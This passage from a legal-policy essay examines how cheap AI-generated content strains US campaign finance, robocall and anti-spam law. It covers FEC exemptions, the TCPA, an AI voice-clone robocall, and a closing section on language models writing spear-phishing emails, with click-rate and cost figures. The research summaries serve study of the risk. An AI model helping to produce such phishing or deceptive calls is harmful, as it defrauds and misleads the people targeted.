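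For email, the FEC explicitly chose money over volume as its measure. An earlier regulation required individuals to add a disclaimer if they sent more than 500 similar unsolicited emails urging a vote for or against a candidate. The FEC abolished that duty for everyone except political committees. It was concerned that the regulation focused on the number of emails rather than on whether anyone had spent money in a way that justified regulation. Sending even thousands of emails cost virtually nothing, so the FEC did not consider them advertising. Political committees must still include a disclaimer when they send more than 500 similar emails. A language model can now word each copy differently, and it is unclear how different the copies must be to stop counting as similar.

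Some commenters wanted the rule to apply only above a minimum price, since an advertisement on a small blog could cost as little as $10 a week. The FEC refused because Congress had set no minimum for other media, though the agency said it might not pursue cases involving trivial sums. Because the rule has no minimum, using AI to lower the cost of a paid placement does not exempt it.

In the cost formula, the 2006 rule depends on exposure cost (e), specifically whether a speaker pays a site owner for exposure. Production cost (p) does not affect whether an online message is a public communication. The FEC also observed that posting often took only the poster's "time and energy." The rule never counted that effort, but the need for it limited how much any one person could post. It was a latent constraint of the kind Surden described, and AI has removed much of it. The idea that people have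 to seek out what they see online is also less accurate now, since video apps show users posts from strangers they have never looked for.

### The exemption for volunteers

The 2006 rule also protects unpaid political activity online by individuals or groups of individuals, which counts as neither a contribution nor an expenditure. The exemption covers people's time and skills, along with the equipment and services they use. The FEC listed computers, software, blog hosting, licensed graphics and subscription fees as examples, and left the list open for future technology. The exemption applies regardless of who owns the equipment or whether the volunteer works with a campaign. According to the FEC's public guide, *Internet communications and activity* (2006), even a group that spends more than $1,000 in this way does not become a political committee.

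Several limits stop committees from using the exemption to hide their own spending. The exemption does not cover work that a campaign pays its employees to do, and a committee that buys computers for volunteers makes an expenditure. Volunteers may pay a "nominal" fee to post on someone else's site. The FEC set no dollar figure for "nominal", but it said that the total matters, not the price per click, which could be as low as ten cents.

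The exemption does not cover an individual's payment for an email list if the individual buys the list at a committee's direction or later passes it to a committee. The FEC regulated these purchases because it reasoned that lists were often expensive, even though sending the emails cost almost nothing.

The exemption also distinguishes between paid people and purchased tools, which matters more now than in 2006. It covers unpaid work and equipment, so a software subscription fits easily but a video editor's wages do not. Someone who replaces a paid crew with AI can therefore move from regulated to exempt spending while producing the same videos.

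### Paid promotion and the cost of creating content

The 2006 wording did not clearly cover paid promotion of social media posts. A committee could post a video for free, pay the platform to show it to more people, and argue that the video needed no disclaimer because the committee had not paid to *place* it. The same video would have needed a disclaimer if bought as an ordinary advertisement. In 2022, the FEC extended its definition beyond websites to apps, digital devices and advertising platforms. It then proposed to include messages "promoted for a fee."

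It received six substantive comments, three in favour and three against. Opponents feared that the change would discourage ordinary citizens from speaking. They also objected that the proposed wording could be read to cover the cost of creating content. A committee pays for staff, design and technology even when it posts for free, and those payments arguably help to promote the message.

The final rule in the FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024) took effect on 1 March 2024. Under the rule, a message counts as promoted only if someone pays the website, device, app or advertising platform to increase the message's circulation, prominence or availability. A message does not count as promoted if the speaker pays only to create it.

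The opponents were concerned about free speech, but the wording they secured also made the rule harder for AI to undermine. A trigger based on creation costs might have applied to a video from a professional studio but missed an identical one from an AI model, whereas a trigger based on payments to platforms applies however the video was made.

Creation costs still count in some circumstances. State parties, for example, may raise some money outside the federal limits. In an example from the FEC's *Internet final rules* (2006), a state party makes a video attacking a federal candidate and pays to post it on another person's website. The party must cover both production and placement with money raised under the federal limits. This restriction would not apply if the party posted the video on its own site.

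A larger dispute concerned Correct the Record, a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and openly coordinated with her campaign. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums but may not contribute to candidates. Because Correct the Record published only unpaid online material, it treated its spending on polls, research, offices, consultants and media training as exempt costs of that material. The Campaign Legal Center complained that this spending amounted to millions of dollars in illegal contributions. The FEC's lawyers recommended pursuing the case, but the commissioners split 2–2 along party lines and dismissed it.

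A federal appeals court disagreed with the dismissal in 2024. It held that only the direct costs of unpaid online content are exempt, because otherwise any coordinated spending could escape the rules as long as it somehow "improves a tweet" (Owens and McCoy, 2024, *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy*). The court wanted the FEC to work out where direct costs end.

That ruling covers much of what an organisation like Correct the Record spent in 2016, but perhaps less of what a successor would need to spend, because AI can do some of the research and drafting that super PACs used to pay consultants to do. An AI subscription used to write posts would probably be a direct cost and therefore exempt. Even if the FEC counted it as a contribution, it would be far smaller than a consultant's fee. The successor would still have to pay for polls and offices.

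### Paid influencers

The FEC left posts by paid influencers, people with large followings on social media, out of the 2024 rule. A video is a public communication if a committee pays a platform to boost it, but not if the committee pays an influencer to post it. The FEC reasoned that influencers decide what to share with followers who have chosen to hear from them. It had treated bloggers similarly in 2006. A committee that paid a blogger had to report the payment, but the blogger did not have to tell readers about it.

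Two Democratic commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, dissented. They argued that influencers must already disclose when a company pays them to recommend toothpaste, and should have to make a similar disclosure when they are paid to recommend a candidate. In *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, Weber (2026) adds that committees' reports are a poor substitute for disclaimers. A committee that pays influencers through an agency can name only the agency in its reports, so voters cannot connect the payment to a post. In the 2024 campaign, the Democratic National Committee and the Harris campaign paid one agency more than $4 million. Weber also cites Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme that offered creators $8,000 a month under contracts that forbade them to reveal the arrangement.

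The exemption is hard to reconcile with the FEC's reasoning in 2006 that a website advertiser pays for access to an established audience in a forum that someone else controls. An influencer's account is also such a forum. One committee paid influencers $5,000 to $15,000 per post in 2024, at least as much as a week of the *Tribune*'s header advertisement had cost. The best defence of the exemption is that influencers, unlike billboards, are people with a right to express their opinions. That is a good reason not to restrict what they post, but a disclaimer would only tell viewers who had paid.

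These payments are also evidence that reaching an audience that trusts the speaker is still expensive, so a disclosure rule based on them would remain useful however cheap video becomes. The rule would not cover unpaid supporters. Weber describes the Dilley Meme Team, a network of Trump supporters that flooded the 2024 campaign with AI-generated content. The Trump campaign gave its members gifts, press credentials and behind-the-scenes footage, but no cash. Weber wants the FEC to require disclosure of any "material connection" to a campaign, the standard the Federal Trade Commission applies to commercial endorsements. That would cover perks, but not supporters who have no connection to the campaign.

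### Five thousand videos

Suppose a woman pays $200 a month for an AI subscription. Over an election year, she uses it to post 5,000 short videos on her own accounts, all urging people to vote against her senator. She spends $2,400, or 48 cents per video.

She is not a political committee, because one person is not a group. If unpaid friends joined her, the volunteer exemption would keep the group from becoming a committee. The $2,400 she spent on the subscription is nearly ten times the amount that triggers an independent expenditure report, but it does not count as an expenditure because she uses the subscription for unpaid online activity. The videos are not electioneering communications, because she does not broadcast them. They are not public communications either, because she has paid nobody to place or promote them, so they need no disclaimer. Only committees have to itemise disbursements.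 She therefore does not have to file anything, and would not have to even if the senator's opponent had asked her to make the videos.

She is exempt because AI let her use software instead of paying people, not because the software was cheap. She would still have nothing to report if the subscription cost $20,000 a month. But if she had paid editors $20 per video, she would have spent $100,000 on other people's labour and would probably have had to report it.

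A registered committee that pays to promote a single video has more legal obligations. Suppose it pays a platform $500 to boost a video with the same message. The video is a public communication and would need a disclaimer even if the committee had paid only $5. The committee must itemise the payment because it exceeds $200, and must report it as an independent expenditure if it has not coordinated with the senator's opponent. At $0.05 per viewing, the YouTube price that Chen and colleagues used, $500 buys 10,000 viewings.

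The woman's 5,000 videos would match that if they averaged two viewings each. If they averaged 200, they would reach a million viewings, which would cost about $50,000 to buy. She may not reach a million, because most posts from unknown accounts attract little attention and platforms can remove accounts that post in bulk. But a few videos that spread widely could be enough, and each further attempt costs her almost nothing.

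A candidate's own campaign can also keep its use of AI out of the detailed accounts. A campaign for the House of Representatives must name any payee that receives more than $200 during the two-year election cycle. If it pays $20 a month for an AI tool, it does not have to name the AI company until the eleventh month, when the payments first exceed $200. Until then, the payments appear only in the campaign's total spending. The campaign would have to name a copywriter who charged $500 for a week's work right away.

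This makes little difference, though. An entry recording $220 for software would not show whether the campaign had produced ten messages or ten thousand. If the campaign pays to distribute them, it will soon spend more than $200 on distribution and have to name the companies it pays. Unlike the 5,000 anonymous videos, the campaign's messages also usually identify their source.

### Corruption and cheap speech

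The FEC deliberately exempted cheap speech. More than half of those who commented on the 2006 rule worried that individuals and small groups would break the law by accident. Unlike corporations, they rarely have lawyers, and their political opponents can file complaints against them. The agency replied that individuals should face almost no burden for what they do online. Removing the exemption and relying on the $250 trigger to catch the 5,000 videos would also catch a pensioner who pays $25 a month to host a political blog that urges people to vote for a candidate.

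The exemption also fits the main purpose of campaign finance law, which is to prevent corruption, in particular politicians owing favours to the people who fund them. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions for this reason. It struck down limits on independent spending and rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to give others a more equal voice. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the freedom to spend independently to corporations and unions. On this view, there is no reason for campaign finance law to restrict someone who persuades a million people by posting videos, because persuading voters is what political speech is for. Deepfake laws address the separate question of whether the videos deceive anyone.

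This argument is stronger against limits on cheap AI speech than against labelling requirements. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure in both cases partly because it helps voters to know who is paying for political messages. In *Citizens United* it upheld disclosure even for spending that it thought could not corrupt anyone. A voter who sees the same argument from 50 accounts might reasonably want to know that one person runs them all. But the Court has also protected anonymous speech by individuals. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Someone who posts videos alone and unpaid has more in common with her than with a super PAC.

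Cheap speech could still create a risk of corruption when a volunteer works with a campaign. A politician's gratitude depends on how useful the help was, not on what it cost the helper. Exempting volunteers was safe partly because each could give only their own time. With AI, a volunteer might give a campaign work that would once have cost $100,000 in wages. The perks the Trump campaign gave the Dilley Meme Team suggest campaigns value such help, although a press credential is a much smaller reward than a favour in office. The FEC declined to regulate in 2006 partly because it had seen no evidence of corruption, and it would need much better evidence than this to change its position.

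### An agency without a quorum

For most of 2025 and 2026, the FEC could not have settled any of these questions. It needs at least four commissioners to approve enforcement or issue an advisory opinion, a formal answer about how the law applies to a planned activity. It lost its quorum in spring 2025, after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired Weintraub, and another resignation later that year left only two members. A volunteer could not have obtained official confirmation that an AI subscription falls within the exemption. CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) noted that the FEC lacked a quorum during what was projected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

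The duties to register and report remained in force. Staff kept publishing reports and flagging missing data and excessive contributions, but they could not act against suspected violations. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting by December 2026. About a third were nearing the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties.

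A Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December, and their confirmation would give the commission four members. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* calls on Congress to put digital advertisements under the same rules as television advertisements. That could extend the electioneering trigger to paid online advertisements, but not to videos that people post for free.

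Issue One points out that four commissioners must agree to open an investigation or penalise a violation. With only two Democrats and two Republicans in office, the vote would have to be unanimous. In the Correct the Record case, the four commissioners who voted split evenly on whether unpaid online advocacy could hide millions of dollars in contributions.

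## Robocall rules and the cost of human callers

The main federal law on unwanted calls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), has no spending threshold. It restricts machines that replace paid callers, with much looser rules for people who dial and talk themselves. This distinction worked while every conversation needed a human caller, because wages limited how many calls anyone could make. An AI agent can now hold a spoken conversation for close to the price of playing a recording.

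### The first fall in cost

Congress passed the TCPA in response to an earlier fall in the cost of calling. In the act's findings, it attributed the growth of telemarketing to "cost-effective telemarketing techniques." It also found that more than 300,000 solicitors called more than 18 million Americans every day. That is about 60 people per solicitor, although some solicitors already used machines.

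The most effective of these techniques was a machine that dialled numbers and played a recording. If a worker reached 60 people a day for $80 in wages, each call cost about $1.33 in labour. A machine that played a message to 1,000 homes a day did the work of about 17 such workers, and its owner paid only for the equipment and the line. These wages and speeds are illustrative, but the saving came from removing hours of human work, as it did with the GPS trackers that Bankston and Soltani priced.

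People complained about more than the volume of calls. A Senate committee reported in 1991 that recorded calls were a greater nuisance than live ones because they could respond only in preprogrammed ways and did "not allow the caller to feel the frustration of the called party." Cellphone owners also paid for the calls they received, including unwanted ones.

### Dialler, voice and consent

Under the TCPA, a call to a cellphone is a robocall if it meets either of two tests. The first is whether the caller used an automatic dialler, which the act defines as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. The second is whether the call uses an artificial or prerecorded voice, however the caller dialled the number.

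A robocall to a cellphone is illegal unless the recipient has consented in advance, there is an emergency, or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has granted an exemption. People can withdraw their consent later, but they may have to do so more than once. The FCC (2026) delayed until 31 January 2027 a rule that would require callers who are asked to stop one kind of message to also stop their robocalls and robotexts on unrelated matters.

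Home landlines have weaker protection. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), noncommercial recorded calls to these lines have been exempt from the consent rule since 1992. A political group may make up to three such calls to a line in 30 days if it offers an automated way to opt out.

Congress and the FCC set looser rules for live callers. Telemarketers must follow the national Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003, but the registry does not cover political calls. A campaign volunteer can therefore dial a stranger's cellphone and ask for a vote without consent.

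### The dialler test after *Facebook v. Duguid*

In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court greatly narrowed the dialler test. Noah Duguid had never had a Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him warnings that someone had tried to log in to his account. He sued under the TCPA, which the FCC and the courts apply to texts as well as calls, and argued that any system that stored numbers and contacted them automatically was an automatic dialler.

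The Court unanimously rejected that argument. It held that a device counts as an automatic dialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. Duguid's reading would have included ordinary smartphones, since they store numbers and can dial them automatically, and their owners could have owed damages for everyday calls. The justices also noted that Congress had been worried specifically about machines that dialled at random or in sequence, because they reached emergency lines and tied up all of a business's numbers at once.

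Random dialling was a sensible way to find customers in 1991. A modern campaign buys a file with voters' names and numbers, so it has little use for a number generator. The definition describes one old method of saving labour, and callers now use others that save as much or more.

Duguid warned that a ruling against him would bring a flood of robocalls. The Court correctly answered that its decision left the voice test alone, but that test does not help people who receive texts, because a federal appeals court held in 2023 that a text message contains no "voice" in the act's sense. The AI texting firms that Javaid described can therefore text long lists of voters without triggering either test, as long as they do not generate the numbers at random.

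Joe Shields petitioned the FCC in May 2026 to bring some of these texts back under the dialler test. He objects to systems where a worker clicks "send" for each message so that the sender can argue that a person, not a machine, is sending them. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) quotes his description of the worker as a "perfunctory human being" who transmits thousands of texts an hour. A worker who is paid $20 an hour and sends 2,000 texts in that time adds one cent to the cost of each. Shields is right that this labour no longer limits the volume of texts, but the FCC would struggle to reconcile his proposal with *Duguid*, because a click does not change where the phone numbers came from.

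### An AI agent on the line

The table shows how the federal consent rule applies to political messages sent to cellphones.

| Method | Human work per message | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer dials and talks | The whole call | No |
| Software dials from a list and a worker talks | The conversation | No |
| Software dials random numbers and a worker talks | The conversation | Yes |
| Software dials and plays a recording | None | Yes |
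| A worker clicks to dial and an AI agent talks | One click | Yes |
| An AI system texts people on a list | None, or one click | Generally no |

For voice calls to people on a list, whether a call needs consent closely tracks how much human labour it takes. This is an implicit trigger, as described earlier. Live political calls were expensive, so Congress had little reason to restrict them, but it did not write their expense into the law as a condition for allowing them.

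Suppose a campaign has $10,000 and pays callers $18 an hour to place 20 calls an hour. Each call costs 90 cents, so the campaign can make about 11,000. If an AI agent costs 10 cents a call, including the line, the campaign can make 100,000. Many people will not pick up or will hang up at once, whether a person or an AI is calling. But a ringing phone still takes a moment of their attention, and the campaign pays nothing for it, whereas it would have to pay Meta or YouTube to show them an ad.

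An AI agent also resolves one of the Senate committee's complaints, since it can answer questions and change the subject, but it doesn't resolve the other. Human callers who are repeatedly sworn at may quit or want more pay, so annoying people can cost their employer money, while an AI agent's calls cost the same however people react.

The FCC closed part of this gap in February 2024, when it ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the TCPA. Callers therefore need consent to use one, even if it is indistinguishable from a person's voice and the AI composes every sentence during the call. The agency didn't need a new statute because the TCPA's voice test depends on where the voice comes from. If Congress had defined robocalls by their stilted delivery or inability to answer questions, calls made with better software would have fallen outside the definition.

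The FCC's ruling on AI voices has several limits. Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* said on the day of the announcement that the TCPA covers election calls only in part, because its voice restriction generally does not apply to noncommercial calls. That is accurate for landlines but too broad for cellphones. The ruling also does not affect human callers who read AI-written scripts. And in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA in lawsuits. A judge could reach a different conclusion about AI voices, although it is hard to see what else "artificial" would mean.

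In August 2024, the FCC proposed also requiring callers to tell people when a call is AI-generated (Federal Register, 2024). Consumer groups told the agency that the calls most likely to deceive are those that hold a conversation or clone someone's voice to hide who is calling (Communications Daily, 2024). Political consultants objected that voters might hang up before the disclosure had finished, in a letter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. This is probably true, but it is also a reason to require the disclosure, since some people would rather not talk to a machine.

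### The call imitating President Biden

The FCC issued its ruling soon after the best-known AI robocall so far. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call.

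Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the call. He had been working for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, $150 to produce the audio. Carpenter told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. Kramer said he had spent about $500 in all, which comes to between 2 and 10 cents a call.

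AI accounted for less of the low price of Kramer's robocalls than the publicity suggested. Playing a recording to thousands of people had been cheap since before the TCPA. Voice cloning affects the fixed cost of making the recording, and Kramer could perhaps have hired an impressionist for a few hundred dollars. AI let someone with no talent for mimicry produce a convincing imitation within minutes.

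The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. XM's *FCC chair asks telecoms to detail efforts* reports that the agency based the proposed fine on its ban on inaccurate caller ID information, so the case did not depend on the new ruling about AI voices. The agency also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network and wrongly vouched for the numbers they displayed. Lingo settled for $1 million, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*.

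At his criminal trial, Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI, and his lawyers argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise the primary. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He still faced the FCC's fine and civil damages, as Swenson (2026) notes in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

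### Damages that grow with volume

The TCPA allows each recipient of an illegal robocall to sue for $500 per call, and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The FCC can separately fine the caller more than $23,000 per call, according to Fortune (2024). None of these amounts depends on what the caller spent.

Per-call damages therefore respond to falling costs in the opposite way from a spending threshold. If a caller spends S dollars at a marginal cost of c, the minimum damages are

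500 × S / c

Cheaper calls increase the damages a caller can owe for each dollar spent. Someone who spends $500 on illegal calls at a dollar each owes $250,000, or $500 per call. At two cents each, the same spending pays for 25,000 calls, and the caller owes $12.5 million.

Damages can become excessive when a company makes many calls. In 2019, a jury found that ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 illegal calls. At the minimum of $500 a call, the damages came to about $925 million. In 2022, an appeals court ordered the trial judge to consider whether that total was unconstitutionally harsh. Congress chose $500 when it expected people to bring small claims over a few calls, and multiplying that amount by millions can bankrupt a business whose calls did each recipient little harm.

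For callers whom nobody can find, however, even an absurd penalty has little effect. The expected penalty for each illegal call is

D × s × k

where D is the penalty per call, s is the share of illegal calls that an enforcer can prove, and k is the share of penalties that it collects.

The FCC's case against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two conservative hoaxers, provides an estimate of s. In 2020, they sent robocalls to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas, falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined them about $5.1 million under the TCPA for 1,141 calls, or $4,500 per call. The agency had to establish each violation separately, so the fine covered at most a few per cent of the calls.

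The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, which puts k at about one dollar in every 30,700. If the agency proves violations for 2 per cent of a caller's calls and collects at that rate, a fine of $4,500 per proven violation comes to an expected 0.3 cents or so for each call placed, less than Kramer paid to place each of his. This calculation combines figures from different cases and ignores private lawsuits, so it indicates only how small the deterrent can become.

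Illegal callers often display false numbers, work from abroad and operate through companies with no assets. The FCC cannot sue to collect an unpaid fine. It must refer the fine to the Justice Department, and the money may be gone by then. A private plaintiff also needs a defendant who can be identified and can pay. Penalties therefore work better against phone companies such as Lingo, which have offices and customers to lose.

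Even there, enforcement has been slow to change behaviour. Fortune reports that the FCC cited Life Corp., another company involved in the New Hampshire calls, in 2003 over illegal recorded advertisements, and that regulators warned Lingo, under an earlier name, in 2022. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC's chairman wrote that some phone companies were still not doing enough to vet their customers. Americans received just over 4.7 billion robocalls in November 2024, according to an industry count in a letter from the National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025). That is about 14 per person, though many were lawful calls such as appointment reminders.

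### The Club for Growth petition

Callers with money and a known address have more reason to obey the rules. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes, planned to spend $175 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Before using AI voices, it petitioned the FCC on 31 August 2026 to let anyone make noncommercial political calls to cellphones with a recorded or AI-generated voice, without the recipient's consent. It wanted to use AI callers before the election on 3 November.

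The petition proposed limiting each caller to three calls in 30 days and requiring an automated way to opt out, as the rules for landlines do. The group argued that AI would let campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, said the FCC should treat political speech at least as well as the automated calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments that it already exempts.

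The Club for Growth also objected to the word "robocall," explaining that a person starts each call before an AI agent takes over, according to *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (Shepardson, 2026). But under the FCC's working definition, any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice is a robocall, whoever dials it. In 2020, FCC staff rejected a similar argument about soundboards, which let a worker listen to a call and press buttons to play recorded replies. The Club for Growth's system requires less of the worker, who only has to start the call.

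Its case for treating cellphones like landlines is better. Cellphones were protected more strictly partly because their owners paid for incoming calls, and most no longer do. Congress also allowed the FCC to exempt calls that cost the recipient nothing. But any exemption must also protect privacy, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that unwanted political calls to cellphones are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls.

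The comparison with package deliveries is weaker because delivery and bank calls have a built-in limit. A courier can notify only people who are expecting parcels, and a bank may call only the number its customer provided. A political group can call every voter whose number it can buy. The labour required used to limit political calls, but under the petition the only limit would be the cap of three calls a month from each group. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, argues that the cap is meaningless because so many campaigns and political committees could each make three calls. If 50 groups called the same voter, the cap would allow 150 calls a month, or five a day. Callers could also take up to ten days to honour a request to stop, which is a long time just before an election.

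Constitutional law only partly supports the Club for Growth. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the entire ban on robocalls to cellphones. The Court found that Congress had unlawfully favoured one kind of speech by exempting calls that collected debts owed to the government, but it removed the exemption and kept the ban. Charities or churches that also wanted to use AI voices could raise the same objection to an exemption for political calls alone.

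Most of the public debate concerned deception. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told Swenson that an AI agent could make false promises about a candidate. False caller ID and voter intimidation would have remained illegal under the petition, so a call like Kramer's would still have broken the law, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the petition would have weakened a major deterrent. Kramer's acquittal supports this argument, because prosecutors trying to prove voter suppression had to convince a jury about his conduct and the status of the election, whereas a recipient suing under the TCPA has to show only that the call used an artificial voice and that nobody had consented to it.

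Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, opposed the petition. The public comment period closed on 19 October. The next day, EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) reported that an FCC spokesperson had described the comment period as routine and said the agency had no plans to move toward an order. The FCC did not grant the exemption before the election and does not appear to have ruled since. It could still grant the exemption for a later campaign, because the request was not limited to 2026.

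## Spam law and the economics of bulk email

Email was nearly free to send long before generative AI, so it shows how law works after the cost of sending has collapsed. The main US statute, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, imposes duties on senders of every commercial email, whatever they spend. It makes bulk sending a crime only when the sender also hides where the messages come from or hijacks someone's computer. AI has done little to the cost of sending, but it has made it cheap to write a convincing email to a particular person. A fraudster can profit from such emails at volumes well below the thresholds for the act's heavier criminal penalties.

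### Duties that apply to every message

In the findings of the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, Congress estimated that unsolicited commercial email made up more than half of all email, up from 7 per cent in 2001. A spending threshold would have missed senders who spent almost nothing. The act instead covers every commercial email, even a single one, and requires accurate sender information, a subject line that isn't misleading, a notice that the email is an advertisement, a postal address and a way to opt out. Senders have ten business days to honour an opt-out request.

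The Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each email that breaks these rules. State attorneys general and internet providers can also sue, but recipients cannot, unlike people who receive illegal robocalls. A state can claim up to $250 per message, usually capped at $2 million, though a court can triple that cap in serious cases. The cap prevents totals like the $925 million ViSalus faced for its calls, but it does not apply to emails with false sender information.

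The act covers only messages that mainly advertise a product or service, so a campaign that emails a million voters to ask for their support has none of these duties.

European law is stricter than American law, which lets a company email an unsolicited advertisement to a stranger. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them marketing email, though it may email its own customers about similar products if it lets them refuse. The directive's preamble justifies the consent rule partly on the grounds that email and automated calls are cheap for the sender and burdensome for the recipient. It allows countries to be more lenient about live calls because those cost the caller more.

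Neither law sets a minimum volume or price for these duties, so cheaper writing does not exempt anyone from them. But enforcing either law requires finding the sender.

### Criminal tiers for volume, loss and gain

The act's criminal provisions are in section 1037 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011). They cover people who send commercial email by breaking into a computer, relaying messages through other computers to disguise their origin, falsifying the technical headers that show where a message came from, registering accounts or domain names under a false identity, or falsely claiming to own internet addresses. They do not make it a crime to send honest advertisements, regardless of how many are sent.

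Each offence also requires "multiple" messages, which means more than 100 in 24 hours, more than 1,000 in 30 days or more than 10,000 in a year. The longer periods cover senders who spread their messages out. Someone who sends 90 a day never passes the daily limit but passes the 30-day limit on the twelfth day.

The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison. It rises to three years if any of the following conditions applies.

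| Condition | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| More than 2,500 messages in 24 hours, 25,000 in 30 days or 250,000 in a year | Nuisance spread over many people and mail servers |
| Losses of $5,000 or more in a year, added up over all victims | Financial harm |
| A gain of $5,000 or more in a year for any one offender | Commercial motive and success |
| At least 20 accounts or 10 domain names registered under a false identity | Effort to avoid detection |
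| Leading three or more accomplices | Organised crime |
| Breaking into a computer to send the messages | Harm to the computer's owner |

The maximum is five years if the offender sent the messages to further another felony or has an earlier conviction for similar conduct.

The volume tier counts every message, even if the wording differs, so a sender cannot lower the count by having AI reword each copy. The loss tier uses the definition of "loss" in the federal computer crime law, which focuses on costs such as investigating an intrusion and repairing a system. Money that a victim gives a fraudster may not qualify as loss, but the gain tier would count it once the fraudster received it.

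### The sender's arithmetic

Let r be the share of messages that lead to a sale, v the sender's revenue per sale and c the marginal cost of a message. Then

profit per message = r × v − c

The best-known measurement of r is in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that its operators were already using to send spam. They changed the links in some of the emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites, where they could count visitors without adding to the spam.

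Over 26 days, the computers in the study tried to send 347,590,389 emails for an online pharmacy. These led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, about $98 each, so revenue per email (r × v) would have been $0.0000079, or $7.86 per million emails.

The going rate for sending spam was a little under $80 per million emails, so a merchant paying it would have lost about $72 per million. Spammers probably kept only about half of each sale, so sending would have had to be 20 times cheaper for them to break even. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators made the campaign profitable by advertising for themselves, so that their costs were little more than the wages of two or three programmers.

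So a cost of less than a hundredth of a cent per message could still decide who made a profit, which helps explain the appeal of proposals to charge senders or make their computers solve puzzles. The researchers strongly warned against applying their conversion rate, which rests on only 28 sales, to other campaigns. But a merchant who paid the going rate would have lost money even with twice as many sales.

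A spending trigger would have failed at the same prices. Sending 250,000 messages, the act's highest volume threshold, cost about $20, so to catch that sender by spending, Congress would have had to regulate anyone who spent $20 on email.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio was probably higher, since the harm estimate covers only the United States while the revenue estimate covers the whole world.

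Much of this harm is the moments people spend deleting messages, which no court could add up. The volume tier is therefore a useful proxy for harm that the loss tier would miss. The gain tier would also miss most of it, because a spammer gaining $7.86 per million emails would have to send about 636 million to gain $5,000.

### The price of a personal message

Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords, installing harmful software or sending money. In spear phishing, the fraudster tailors the email to its recipient. The security company Barracuda Networks found that spear phishing made up 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but played a part in 66 per cent of data breaches. Spear phishing was rare because someone had to research each target and write each message.

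AI has greatly reduced that work. An early estimate, in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), put the cost of an attack with a language model at $0.25 for ordinary phishing and $0.34 for automated spear phishing, which is more effective.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well such emails work. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned the participants to four groups and counted how many in each group clicked on a link.

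| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with a person free to correct it | 56% |

The AI found accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of its targets. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person when they did the same work by hand for four people, while the AI did it for about four cents.

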